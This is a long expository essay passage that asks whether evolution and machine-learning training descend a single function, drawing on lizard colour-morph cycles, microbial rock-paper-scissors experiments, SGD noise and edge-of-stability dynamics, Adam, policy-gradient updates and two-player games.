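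The yellow males' copies of the region didn't form a group of their own, and a search of the rest of the genome found no other gene for yellow. Corl and colleagues therefore rejected the three-allele model. They propose that a male with a B turns blue if he wins a territory and yellow if he doesn't. This would be phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to develop in several ways, which is different from plasticity in Nagel's sense. Some yellow males do turn blue late in the breeding season, usually when a territory falls vacant.

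The evidence for this trigger is less direct than the evidence about the genes. Sinervo and Lively estimated the heritability of throat colour at 0.96, which would mean that inherited differences explain nearly all the variation in colour. This is hard to reconcile with blue and yellow males sharing a genotype, unless perhaps relatives also tend to share the conditions that turn males yellow.

Fourteen years of field surveys provided another test of whether blue and yellow males share a genotype. If they do, their frequencies should rise and fall together, and orange should move the opposite way. If there are three alleles instead, all three colours should show weak negative correlations, because a gain for one allele is a loss for the others. Blue and yellow were positively correlated (P = 0.032), and blue and orange were strongly negatively correlated (P = 0.001). The test statistics imply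 correlations of about 0.57 and −0.78. The positive correlation is stronger evidence for a shared genotype, because three frequencies that add up to one tend to be negatively correlated whatever the genetics.

### Simulations with two alleles

Corl and colleagues next asked whether two alleles could sustain the game. They simulated populations in which OO males are orange and some proportion of the males with a B allele turn yellow, with payoffs taken from the earlier studies of territories and paternity. Both alleles persisted over a wide range of proportions. When too few males turned yellow, the O allele predominated because little limited the spread of orange males.

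Only some versions of the model cycled. One version adjusted the mix of blue and yellow males every generation to the most successful mix, then shifted it so that 30% more males became blue. Its cycle lasted six generations, close to the cycle of about five years in nature. The old three-allele model was a poor match, with a cycle of 44 generations.

The two models also differ in how often they lose an allele by chance. Corl and colleagues ran each one 1,000 times for 1,000 generations with random changes in frequency. In a population of 100, the three-allele model lost an allele in 91% of runs. The two-allele model lost one in 3% of runs when 40% of males with a B allele turned yellow, and in none when the mix of blue and yellow was adjusted to the best one each generation. Populations this small are plausible, since Sinervo and Lively mapped the home ranges of only 180 to 316 adults a year.

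### What a single allele frequency implies

Corl and colleagues' model has a consequence for Fowler's argument, though this is an inference, as they don't discuss potential functions. Selection changes the population between generations through what the lizards inherit, which for throat colour is mainly the O or B allele. If mating is random and selection acts alike on both sexes, the frequency of B determines the proportions of BB, OB and OO lizards, so this one number describes the heritable state.

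If the proportion of B males that turn yellow also depends only on this number, a continuous-time model of the process has a potential and cannot cycle, as with the orchids. The simulated cycles must then come from something else, such as discrete generations, a delay or a further variable.

Discrete generations can be enough to produce a cycle. Suppose two types do equally well when they are equally common, but a type that has fallen to 20% leaves 16 times as many offspring per head as its rival. Twenty of the rare type and 80 of the common one then leave offspring in the ratio 320 to 80, so the rare type jumps to 80% of the next generation. Its rival, now at 20%, has the same advantage, so the population returns to its original proportions one generation later. In continuous time, the rare type's share would have risen more slowly as it approached 50% and stopped there. Gradient descent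 with a step size of 1.0 overshot in the same way.

A delay could have a similar effect, for instance if the number of males that turn yellow depended on how crowded the territories had been the year before. Describing the population may also take more than one variable, because only males play this game and the frequency of B can therefore differ between breeding males and breeding females. Corl and colleagues mention climate and the effect of population density on the females' colour types as possible causes of cycles.

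The genetic results also change the interpretation of one of the three replacements. When blue males replaced yellow ones between 1994 and 1995, the frequency of B need not have changed much, because more B males may have turned blue. There are only two inherited types, O and B. O spreads when most B males are blue, and B spreads when enough of them are yellow. The 14-year correlations fit this account, since blue and yellow rise together while orange falls, which is more of a back-and-forth movement than a cycle through three types.

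The textbook example therefore supports premise 2 less directly than Fowler assumed. If the lizards return to an earlier state, the closed-loop argument still applies, whatever the mechanism. But a defender of evolutionary goals can now say that selection moves the population toward a balance between O and B and keeps overshooting it. That reply wasn't available when the lizards seemed to be three inherited types replacing one another in a cycle.

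### A new form of wall lizard

Common wall lizards in Italy also have three throat colours: white, yellow and orange. Tobias Uller and colleagues collected colour data from 220 populations and found that yellow and orange disappear wherever a new form of the lizard spreads. According to the Max Planck Society's *‘Hulk’ wall lizards cause millions of years of color diversity to disappear* (2026), this form is large, aggressive and patterned in green and black, and its throat is always white. It has been spreading from the region around Rome.

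Populations that acquired the new green-and-black body pattern by interbreeding lost their yellow and orange throats too. Physical linkage between the genes for body pattern and throat colour does not explain the loss. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (2026) attributes it to a change in competition. All three throat colours can persist if each has an advantage when rare, but the arrival of a new type of lizard can remove that advantage by changing which lizards win.

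It isn't clear that the colour morphs of wall lizards ever had rock-paper-scissors dynamics. The Max Planck Society links their colours to different reproductive strategies, but *No evidence for differential sociosexual behavior and space use in the color morphs of the European common wall lizard* reports that a search for such differences in behaviour found none. If the state includes body pattern as well as throat colour, these populations have changed in one direction, towards the new form.

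### Three strains of bacteria

Bacteria reproduce fast enough for biologists to watch many generations within a week. In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale built a rock-paper-scissors community from three strains of *Escherichia coli*. One strain made a toxin, one was sensitive to it and one was resistant. The toxin-maker killed the sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, because resistance makes it harder to take up nutrients. The resistant strain outgrew the toxin-maker, because carrying the toxin genes slows growth.

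The biologists grew all three together in shaken flasks and on agar plates, and moved a sample to fresh food every 24 hours, or about ten generations. For some plates, they pressed the colony onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto it, so that every patch of bacteria kept its place. For others, they pressed the old plate onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the patches.

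On the undisturbed plates, all three strains were still abundant when the experiment ended after about 66 generations. Photographs showed resistant patches advancing on toxin-makers and toxin-makers advancing on sensitive patches. They couldn't show sensitive patches advancing on resistant ones, because those two strains grow equally dense, but the sensitive strain's numbers didn't steadily fall, so it was presumably displacing the resistant strain in places. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the sensitive and toxin-making strains both became undetectable and the resistant strain took over.

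The same three-way dominance left only one strain when the bacteria mixed freely, but all three strains persisted when they competed only with their neighbours. Neither outcome is a cycle in the overall frequencies. On the undisturbed plates, the strains replaced one another locally, with each patch passing from one to the next, but a week was too short to tell whether the arrangement of patches would ever return to an earlier one. The experiment had to end then because the sensitive strain was producing resistant mutants.

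### Yeast that lose to their ancestors

The lizards and bacteria compete with rivals alive at the same time. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found a similar pattern between the ancestors and descendants of a single population. They let yeast evolve for 1,000 generations and froze samples along the way, so they could thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

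Yeast from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the original yeast, and yeast from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than yeast from generation 335. Yet yeast from generation 1,000 often lost to the original yeast, and could win only if it began at a high enough frequency. If the gains had added up, it would have been about 5% fitter than the original.

The cause was a virus that lives inside the yeast cells and is passed on to their offspring. It makes a toxin that kills other yeast, and it protects its host from that toxin. By generation 335 the virus no longer made the toxin but still gave protection, and by generation 1,000 it did neither. No toxin was left around the late yeast by then, so they needed protection only when Buskirk and colleagues mixed them with their ancestors. When the virus was removed from the ancestors, the late yeast beat them by 4.3% at every starting frequency.

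Selection acted at two levels. Mutations in the yeast's own genes made the cells grow better, while within each cell the viruses that had lost the toxin outcompeted those that still made it. Putting the generation-335 virus into the original yeast did not measurably help or harm the cells. About half of the 142 populations Buskirk and colleagues tested had lost some or all of their killing ability by the end, and around 10% had lost both killing and protection.

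Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, present the result as an example of "evolution going round in circles" and as a warning against seeing purpose in evolution. It shows that a population can repeatedly beat its predecessors without gaining an advantage over its original ancestor, so beating a predecessor cannot serve as a measure of progress. But the yeast evolved in one direction, from toxin and protection to protection alone and then to neither, and the ancestor was reintroduced from a thawed sample. Neither killing nor protection reappeared in any of the 142 populations once it had been lost. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that competitive fitness is the quantity that increases, but it does not affect premise 2.

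### Hosts against past and future parasites

Biologists can also thaw ancestors to help distinguish a cycle from steady improvement. In a time-shift experiment, they expose hosts from one date to parasites from earlier, the same and later dates. If parasites keep getting better at infecting hosts in general, later parasites should do best and earlier ones worst. If they instead adapt to whichever hosts are common and lose that adaptation when the hosts change, parasites from the same date as the hosts should do best.

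Biologists have found the first pattern in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that attacks it. Viruses from two transfers earlier infected the bacteria less well than contemporary viruses did, and viruses from two transfers later infected them better.

Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues reported the other pattern from a Belgian pond in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007). They studied water fleas and a bacterium that sterilises them, both of which leave dormant stages in the mud. Each two-centimetre layer of mud holds two to four years of deposits, and the oldest layer was at most 39 years old. The researchers hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to bacteria from the same layer, the layer below and the layer above. On average, bacteria from the same layer infected 65% of the water fleas, compared with 55% for bacteria from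 the older layer below and 57% for bacteria from the newer layer above.

Contemporary bacteria did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11. The overall effect was on the edge of statistical significance (P = 0.05), and it was clear only in the experiment that used three samples of bacteria per layer, not in the one that used a single sample. But The Molecular Ecologist's *It takes all the sequencing you can do, just to keep up* (2019) describes a laboratory experiment by Papkou and colleagues with the same outcome. Worms that had evolved alongside a bacterium had lower fitness when infected by bacteria from their own time than by past or future ones.

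The result of such a test depends on how far apart the samples are. Decaestecker and colleagues built a model in which parasites track common host types in cycles, and found that parasites from the near future were the most infective. The peak moved to contemporary parasites only when they averaged over about as many generations as a layer of mud contains, and it vanished with more averaging. A cycle can therefore look just like steady improvement over a short interval, and the viruses that infected better two transfers later might have been on the rising part of a cycle.

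A peak at the present also does not prove that earlier types return. Parasites that adapted to a series of entirely new host types would produce the same peak. Detecting a return would require going further back in time and finding that parasite success rises again, as it does in the model.

There was also evidence of a one-way change in the pond. Infectivity had no trend over the decades, but the bacteria came to produce more spores in each host and to reduce the water fleas' fertility more. While this continued, the water fleas and their parasites together were not returning to an earlier state, even if the genes for infection were cycling.

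### How common cycles are

Cycles in these games require frequency dependence, which is common even among bacteria living on one sugar in a flask. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) took five beneficial mutations from a long-running experiment on *E. coli*, built strains with one or two of them, and made pairs of strains compete from four starting frequencies. Fitness depended on frequency in about 80% of the pairs. One reason is that a fast-growing strain uses up the sugar sooner when it is common, which leaves less time for its advantage to build up.

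Most of these effects only reduced a winning strain's advantage as it spread. In at least two pairs, the advantage switched to the other strain, which could let both coexist. Ascensao and colleagues also found several sets of three strains in which the result of one contest didn't follow from the other two. But they count any such mismatch as a failure of transitivity, including cases where A beats B by more than expected, so their results don't show that loops of dominance are common.

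Biologists disagree about how common full rock-paper-scissors is, partly because they disagree about what to count. Sinervo and Calsbeek concluded that its dynamics are "common in nature", while Corl and colleagues write that examples outside the side-blotched lizard "remain rare". Sinervo and Calsbeek analysed four mating systems and found rock-paper-scissors in three of them, those of the lizard, a damselfly and a marine isopod. But their definition includes games in which every common type loses to the rare ones, as in the damselfly. This advantage for rare types tends to hold a population near a balance, much as it does with the orchids.

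Sinervo later reported a second lizard species with the same rock-paper-scissors game. In the account from UC Santa Cruz, orange males win by force, white-bellied males by cooperation and yellow males by deception, and each beats one of the others. Corl and colleagues expect more cases to turn up now that the game is known not to require all three strategies to be inherited, because many species have three kinds of male and some flexibility in which kind a male becomes. They also point out that a game with three inherited types is hard to start, because if paper evolves in a population of rock, it replaces rock before scissors can appear. A single mutation can avoid this problem by adding a third competing type to a species whose males already develop in two ways.

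Side-blotched lizards have kept their three colours for millions of years over a wide area, but they have also lost the polymorphism eight times, so even an established game can end.

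## Whether training on a single loss descends one function

The other half of Fowler's contrast is that SGD on a single loss steadily descends one function, the loss itself. This is exactly true of idealised training. In practice, developers sample the data, take large steps and add momentum, and each of these affects which function, if any, training descends.

### Gradient descent in continuous time

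Suppose a network's weights w move continuously against the slope of the loss L, so that dw/dt = −h∇L(w), where h is the step size. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give the rate at which the loss then changes, which follows from the chain rule:

dL/dt = ∇L · dw/dt = −h|∇L|²

The square of the slope can't be negative, so the loss falls until the slope is zero. The loss is a potential in ordinary distance, and this idealised process meets even the strongest version of premise 1.

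The result is weaker when training takes separate steps. In the earlier model with loss (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so with a step size of 0.1 the formula gives a fall of 0.1 × 36 = 3.6. The first step lowers the loss by only 3.24, because the slope flattens along the way. For any loss with constant curvature k and a step size of h, the exact fall is h(1 − hk/2) times the squared slope. When hk exceeds 2, the fall is negative and the loss rises, which is the overshooting described earlier.

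### Random samples of data

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, note that SGD's estimate of the slope is unbiased: averaged over all possible samples, it equals the slope of the full loss. The average step therefore points downhill, but this doesn't imply that the loss falls on average.

If a data set contains two numbers, 2 and 4, and the loss on each is its squared distance from a weight w, then the full loss is the average of the two losses, (w − 3)² + 1. Each training step moves w down the gradient of the loss on one number, chosen at random, with a step size of 0.1. From w = 0, a step takes w to 0.4 or 0.8, and the full loss falls from 10 to 7.76 or 5.84. From the minimum at w = 3, a step takes w to 2.8 or 3.2, and the full loss rises from 1 to 1.04. Averaged over the two possible steps, the full loss falls only when w is more than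 1/3 away from 3.

No other function of w falls at every step either. If w is 3 − 1/9 and the sample is 4, the next weight is 3 + 1/9. If the next sample is 2, the weight returns to 3 − 1/9. Any function of w is then back at its starting value, so it cannot have fallen on both steps.

A function can still fall if the state is a distribution of weights. Suppose very many copies of this model are each trained on their own random samples. If D is their average squared distance from 3, the next step changes it to 0.64D + 0.04. The gap between D and 1/9 therefore shrinks by 36% at every step, and the copies settle into a steady spread around the minimum.

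*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes the general case using the thermodynamic free energy, F = U − TS. U is the expected training loss, S is the entropy of the distribution of weights (a measure of how spread out it is), and T is an effective temperature that rises with the step size. Training at a fixed step size minimises F, so the weights end up more spread out, and the loss higher, than if training minimised U alone. When T is zero, F equals U.

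This result is weaker than it looks, because a function of the distribution can fall even if the individuals in it circulate endlessly. For the people who moved between three rooms in one direction, relative entropy also fell until the share of people in each room settled, even though everyone kept going round.

### Circulation near a minimum

SGD can circulate. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, proved that in a continuous-time model of SGD, a free energy falls until the distribution of weights settles. But its energy term is the training loss only if the noise from sampling is equally strong in every direction. In the networks they examined, the noise was very uneven, with a covariance matrix whose rank was about 1% of the number of weights. They concluded that the weights tend to travel in closed loops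 rather than just jitter around a minimum.

A loss with two weights shows how random kicks can produce steady rotation. Suppose the loss is x²/2 + 3y²/2, which is three times as curved in y as in x, and the noise always kicks both weights by the same amount in the same direction. A kick moves the state from the origin to (1, 1). The state then slides back along the curve y = x³, because y shrinks three times as fast as x, and after one unit of time it is at about (0.37, 0.05). This path goes out along the diagonal and returns below it, making a clockwise loop. A kick to (−1, −1) also produces a clockwise loop, so the two don't cancel.

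Noise causes this only if it is out of line with the directions of curvature. Unequal noise isn't enough, although Chaudhari and Soatto write as if it were. If the noise in x is independent of the noise in y, the state returns along each axis by the way it came, however much stronger one is than the other. Huang and Deng report that noise and curvature are closely aligned in many large networks, but that the approximation behind this finding can be poor.

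The direct evidence for loops was also modest. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network for 100,000 passes through shrunken images of handwritten digits and looked for regular frequencies in the movement of its weights. They found slow periodic components and correlations over long intervals, which rule out simple random jitter. But the frequencies didn't form sharp peaks, and no one observed the weights completing a loop.

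Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, followed this up by taking five image-recognition networks that had finished training and training them for ten more passes through the data. Performance stayed level, but the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed and got further and further from where they had started. Kunin and colleagues attribute the drift to many simultaneous oscillations that are out of step with one another. They derived the oscillations exactly for linear regression, where the state includes the weights' velocities, and found the same patterns in a large network.

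Circulation also needs noise that persists at the minimum. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied networks built only from matrix multiplications, which learn the components of a task in order of size. If the labels contain no errors, the sampling noise along each component vanishes once the network has learned it, and SGD ends where noiseless training would. Noise slowed the learning of the components but did not change their order. The derivation assumes specially arranged weights, though experiments without that arrangement gave qualitatively similar results.

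Theorists now treat persistent circulation as a normal feature of SGD, but Huang and Deng point out that most rigorous work still relies on the continuous-time approximation. Where circulation occurs, no function of the weights keeps falling along a single run. The free energy falls until the steady state is reached and then stays constant, much as the function in Conley's theorem stops falling once the system reaches a cycle.

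### Steps large enough to make the loss oscillate

Removing the randomness doesn't make the loss fall steadily. Cohen and colleagues trained a network on a fixed set of images, using the full data at every step and a step size of 0.01. At this step size, gradient descent overshoots by more each time if the curvature exceeds 2/0.01 = 200. The sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, rose during training and reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate along that direction, and the loss went up. Eventually the sharpness dropped below 200, the oscillations died down, and the cycle started again. Over longer spans, the loss kept falling. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

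The loss yx²/2 shows why the sharpness drops. For positive y it is a valley along x = 0, and y is its sharpness across the valley. The slope in y is x²/2, so gradient descent reduces y whenever x is not zero. With a step size of 0.1, the critical sharpness is 20. Starting from x = 1 and y = 21, x changes sign at every step and grows, and the loss climbs from 10.5 to about 33 in ten steps. By then y has fallen just below 20, so the oscillations shrink, the loss falls towards zero, and y settles at about 18.6.

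In this example the sharpness falls at every step, so the sharpness, not the loss that the process is supposed to descend, is a Lyapunov function. In real networks the sharpness isn't a Lyapunov function either, because training pushes it back up.

Cohen and colleagues recovered a steadily falling function by averaging out the oscillations. Their "central flow" is a smooth path that follows the average position of the oscillating weights. When one direction is at the critical sharpness, the flow removes the part of the loss gradient that would raise the sharpness further and moves against the remainder, g. The loss along the path therefore changes at the rate −h|g|², which is never positive. It falls no faster than it would under the formula for continuous gradient descent, because the length of g is at most that of the full gradient.

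The loss at the average position is therefore a Lyapunov function for the flow, and Cohen and colleagues call it a "hidden progress metric". The loss a developer sees is higher because the weights are up on the valley walls. Cohen and colleagues closely predicted the path and the smoothed loss curve for several kinds of network, but their derivation is informal, and its predictions are less accurate when steps are very large or the loss spikes suddenly. The derivation covers only training on the full data, and they left the case of training on random samples open.

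Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow from a function of two successive weight settings, w and w′, which the physicist's term "action" would also fit:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2h)

This "edge coupling" is flat exactly where gradient descent stands still or alternates between two points. For the loss (w − 3)² with a step size of 1, it simplifies to (w + w′ − 6)²/2, which is flat for every pair of weights that add up to 6. One such pair is 0 and 6, which the earlier model alternated between.

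The edge coupling generates the motion without the motion descending it. In Regis and Chewi's other smooth model, the midpoint between successive weights moves down the function while the distance between them moves up it. This resembles a two-player zero-sum game more than descent. A single function can therefore completely determine how a process moves without ranking its states from worse to better.

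### Momentum and Adam

Many training methods use momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. Kunin and colleagues model this as a ball with mass h(1 + β)/2 and friction 1 − β, where h is the step size and β is the share of its velocity the ball keeps at each step. With h = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the loss (w − 3)² falls from 9 to 5.76, 1.90 and 0.03, then rises to 0.86 and 3.03 as the weight moves past the minimum.

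In continuous time and without noise, the energy still falls, as it did for the marble with a little friction. The energy here is the loss plus half the mass times the squared speed, and it decreases at a rate equal to the friction coefficient times the squared speed. It depends on both the weights and their velocities, so it is a Lyapunov function only if the state includes the velocities, as the marble's state did.

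Adam, a very common training method, combines momentum with a separate scaling of each weight's step. It keeps a running average of the squared slope of the loss with respect to each weight and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. If training uses the full data, continuous time and no momentum, the loss still falls under this scaling, because dividing by a positive number changes how fast each weight moves but not its direction.

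The division causes more trouble when the slopes come from random samples, because an unusually large slope also increases its own divisor. Sashank Reddi and colleagues used this in 2018 to show that Adam can fail to converge to the best solution of a very simple problem. In an example like theirs, a weight w between −1 and 1 has the losses 3w, −w and −w on three data points. The average loss is w/3, so the best value of w is −1. Suppose training goes through the points in order without momentum, and the latest squared slope makes up 90% of the running average.

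| Data point | Slope | Running average of squared slope | Change in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8.21 | −1.05h |
| Second | −1 | 1.72 | +0.76h |
| Third | −1 | 1.07 | +0.97h |

The first slope is three times as large as the others, but the step it produces is hardly longer than theirs. Each pass raises w by 0.68h until w reaches 1, the worst value allowed. From one pass to the next, the process moves steadily along a function, but it moves up the loss. With the longer running averages that developers normally use, the process finds the minimum in this example. However, Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed length of memory there is another example in which it fails to do so.

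Such cases don't mean that Adam usually climbs its loss. Regis and Chewi extended the central flow to momentum and Adam, and the extended flow tracked the weights' average path during training in several kinds of network.

### Temporal-difference learning

Each method so far has started from the gradient of a loss. Some methods for a single learner use an update that, even in theory, isn't the gradient of any function.

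One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The value of a situation is the total reward the program can expect from then on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference learning updates its estimate of this value using its estimate for the next situation. After a move from situation A to situation B with reward r, it shifts the estimate for A towards r plus γ times the estimate for B.

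Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, remark that this update isn't generally a gradient, and a two-step example proves it. Let A always lead to B, and let B always end the episode. If a and b are the two estimates, the average update is

da/dt = r₁ + γb − a, db/dt = r₂ − b

The first component changes with b at the rate γ, but the second doesn't change with a, so the Jacobian is not symmetric and the update has no potential in ordinary distance. This asymmetry arises because the method moves A's estimate towards B's but not B's towards A's, whereas the gradient of a squared difference between them would move both.

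Changing the metric doesn't always give the process a potential. Suppose that A leads to B, B to C and C back to A. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian are then −1 + γ times each of the three cube roots of 1. Two of these aren't real, so the estimates circle as they approach the correct values. As with the simple spiral, no smooth metric that covers the rest point gives the process a potential.

They do close in, though. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the errors in the three estimates. Their squared sum changes at the rate

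2γ(e₁e₂ + e₂e₃ + e₃e₁) − 2(e₁² + e₂² + e₃²)

The first bracket is never larger than the second, so for γ below 1 the expression is negative until every error is zero. The total squared error is therefore a strict Lyapunov function, and this process meets the third version of premise 1 but not the first two. Nota and Thomas cite a more general guarantee of convergence for estimates that are linear in their parameters, but it doesn't extend to neural networks, for which temporal-difference learning can diverge.

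### The discounted policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of a program's actions directly. To follow the gradient of discounted reward, an update must multiply the contribution of the decision at time t by γᵗ. Nota and Thomas found that all eight popular algorithms they checked leave this factor out, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

They then proved that the simplest update of this type need not be the gradient of anything. In their counterexample, a program can either stop or continue at its first decision, and if it continues, it can earn a reward of 1 at its second. Let p be the probability that it continues, q the probability that it then takes the reward, and θ₁ and θ₂ the parameters that control them through the usual S-shaped curve. The updates are

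dθ₁/dt = γp(1 − p)q, dθ₂/dt = pq(1 − q)

The two cross-derivatives are γp(1 − p)q(1 − q) and p(1 − p)q(1 − q). They differ whenever γ is less than 1, so no potential exists under the ordinary Euclidean metric.

In this case, changing the metric makes the update a gradient again. The discounted reward is γpq, and its gradient has the same first component as the update and γ times the second. If γ is above zero and a step in θ₂ counts as √γ times as long as an equal step in θ₁, the update is the gradient of the discounted reward. Omitting the factor of γ only makes the second decision learn faster. Nota and Thomas caution that an update can increase an objective without being its ordinary gradient.

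Their other example is more damaging. A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 at every decision. At the first decision, action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays −1. At the second, action 1 pays −2 and leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 pays 2 and leads to −100. Action 1 is better overall, and it is better at the start even for a program that counts only immediate rewards. With γ = 0, the discounted reward is the first payment alone, 2p − 1 on average. But the update gives full weight to the second decision's immediate payment as well, and the parameter changes at the rate

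2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p)

The program learns to choose action 2 every time, which yields the lowest possible reward with or without discounting. The process has a potential because it has only one parameter. The slope of 2p − 1 with respect to that parameter is 2p(1 − p), so the update is exactly gradient descent on the reward it is meant to increase. The process therefore fails despite having a potential, whereas losing the potential did little harm in the first example.

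Nota and Thomas say that similar failures can occur with discount factors of 0.99 or more if the task is long enough, but they acknowledge that these methods work well in practice, for reasons that remain unclear. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of total, undiscounted reward.

### Data and rewards that change with the model

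Reinforcement learning can still follow a single function even though its data depend on what the program does. Expected reward is a fixed function of the program's parameters as long as the task stays the same, and a correct policy gradient accounts for how a change in behaviour changes the situations that follow. But an update that treats the data as fixed when the program has influenced them may not follow the gradient of any single function.

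Imagine a model that publishes two forecasts, u and v, and suppose that people react so that the actual outcomes are u − v and v + u. The model is retrained continuously, at each moment following the slope of its squared error on the latest outcomes. The errors are v and −u, so with half the squared error as the loss,

du/dt = −v, dv/dt = u

The forecasts move in a circle. Each small adjustment would reduce the error if the outcomes stayed fixed, but people react to the forecasts and change the outcomes, so the loss, (u² + v²)/2, never changes. If the update accounted for these reactions, it would descend this loss and bring both forecasts to zero.

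Some popular algorithms optimize a series of temporary functions. PPO, a policy gradient method, collects a batch of the program's behaviour, builds a stand-in objective from it, trains the program on that objective for a while and then collects a new batch. Nota and Thomas note that such an objective has a well-defined gradient while its data are fixed, but that how the program moves as the batches change is a separate question. The reward can also change, for instance if developers use the program's latest answers to retrain the model that assigns it.

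Training in several stages raises a simpler problem. Developers of current language models usually train them first to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on people's preferences or on automatic checks. Each stage has its own objective, and progress on a later one can undo progress on an earlier one. For example, if a model has a single weight w that starts at 0, training on (w − 3)² and then on (w − 1)² moves w up to 3 and back down to 1. The weight passes 2 in both directions, so no function of w can decrease throughout training.

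Almost any path that doesn't cross itself has some function that falls along it. A language model with billions of weights will hardly ever return to exactly the same setting, so its training path may well have such a function. One can also always add the stage number to the state, which brings back the trivial clock. "The loss" of a language model is therefore the loss of a particular stage. Anyone who claims that training as a whole descends one function has to specify that function, because none of the stages provides it.

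### Selection as noisy gradient ascent

In an online post, Oliver Sourbut asked when natural selection behaves like SGD. In the simplest of the post's three models, a genome is a point in a continuous space, and a fixed function f gives its score. A parent produces an exact copy and a mutant, with mutations equally likely in every direction. The higher the mutant scores relative to the copy, the more likely it is to win.

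Suppose that mutations move a genome 0.1 to the left or right, and that f rises to the right with a slope of 2. A mutant to the right then has an advantage of 0.2, and a mutant to the left has a disadvantage of 0.2. If the first wins 55% of the time and the second wins 45% of the time, then 55% of the successful mutants lie to the right. The average successful step is 0.01 to the right, and doubling the slope roughly doubles it. In many dimensions the same reasoning applies to each direction, so for very small mutations the average step points along the gradient of f. The same result holds in Sourbut's other models, which cover populations in which one mutation spreads at a time and populations that mix their genes while many mutations spread at once.

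Sourbut at first called this an equivalence, and the blogger nostalgebraist objected. In SGD the noise comes from the sample of data, so it can be correlated across weights. If every data point that pushes one weight up also pushes a second one up, the noise always pushes both in the same direction. Sourbut's mutations are equally likely in all directions, so they have no such correlation. The average step length in Sourbut's model also depends on the slope in a way the model does not specify, whereas SGD has a set step size.

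nostalgebraist added that the gradient was bound to appear. A method that only compares scores at very close points, and treats all directions alike, has no other direction to follow. Sourbut conceded that the noise doesn't match, but placed the models in a wider family of noisy gradient methods that includes momentum and Adam. nostalgebraist replied that by this standard nearly every optimiser would be equivalent to gradient descent, although people invent new ones precisely because the differences matter.

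I think nostalgebraist is right about the word "equivalence", because the noise differs. In the valley above, the weights circulated because the random kicks to the two weights were correlated. Sourbut's mutations are spread evenly, so in the limit of small mutations the first model drifts up f without circulating. With a fixed f, this model of selection is therefore closer to climbing a potential than SGD is, which is an odd result for Fowler's contrast.

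All of this depends on f being fixed, which Sourbut lists as the first assumption and says isn't true of real selection. When a genome's score depends on the rest of the population, selection is, in Sourbut's words, "locally equivalent to SGD but globally more like self-play", in which a model improves by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself. At any moment selection favours whatever does best against the present population, just as the forecasting model always reduces its error on the present outcomes. Extinct rivals no longer affect selection, so successive gains need not produce overall improvement. Sourbut suggests, for example, that a chicken might well lose to a velociraptor.

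## Adversarial and multi-agent training

Developers sometimes train two or more models together, each with its own loss. Each model's loss then depends on the others' weights, so every model can descend its own loss at each moment even if no single function of all the weights decreases. Of the kinds of machine training, this one most resembles the lizards' selection, and it makes Fowler's contrast between evolution and training hard to maintain.

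### One learner lowers xy and the other raises it

The smallest case has two learners. The first controls a number x and changes it to lower the product xy, and the second controls y and changes it to raise xy. The product has slope y in the x-direction and slope x in the y-direction, so in continuous time

dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x

The state follows the same rule as the two forecasts in the previous section, so x² + y² again stays constant. The state circles the origin, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and never gets closer to it.

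On a computer the learners move in steps. If both take a step of size h at the same moment, x becomes x − hy and y becomes y + hx. The new squared distance from the origin is

(x − hy)² + (y + hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

With h = 0.1, x² + y² grows by 1% a step, or about 2.7-fold in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth without stopping it. The outward spiral has a strict Lyapunov function, because x² + y² rises at every step, but this function only measures the learners' distance from the one state in which neither could do better.

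### Separating descent from rotation

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, split the behaviour of any such system into two parts. They average each entry of the system's Jacobian with its mirror image across the diagonal, which gives a symmetric matrix. Subtracting this from the Jacobian leaves an antisymmetric matrix, whose mirror-image entries are equal and opposite.

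If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the learners jointly descend a single function. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the mathematics of frictionless motion, and prove that it has a conserved quantity. The xy game is Hamiltonian because its Jacobian has zeros on the diagonal and −1 and 1 off it. Harmonic games play a role similar to that of Hamiltonian games when players have finitely many choices.

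A conflict of interest between learners doesn't guarantee rotation. Suppose the first learner changes x to lower x² + y², while the second changes y to raise it. The game is zero-sum, but together the learners follow dx/dt = −2x, dy/dt = 2y, which is gradient descent on x² − y², a function that is neither learner's loss. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi et al., 2019) calls the function that learners jointly descend in a potential game "implicit".

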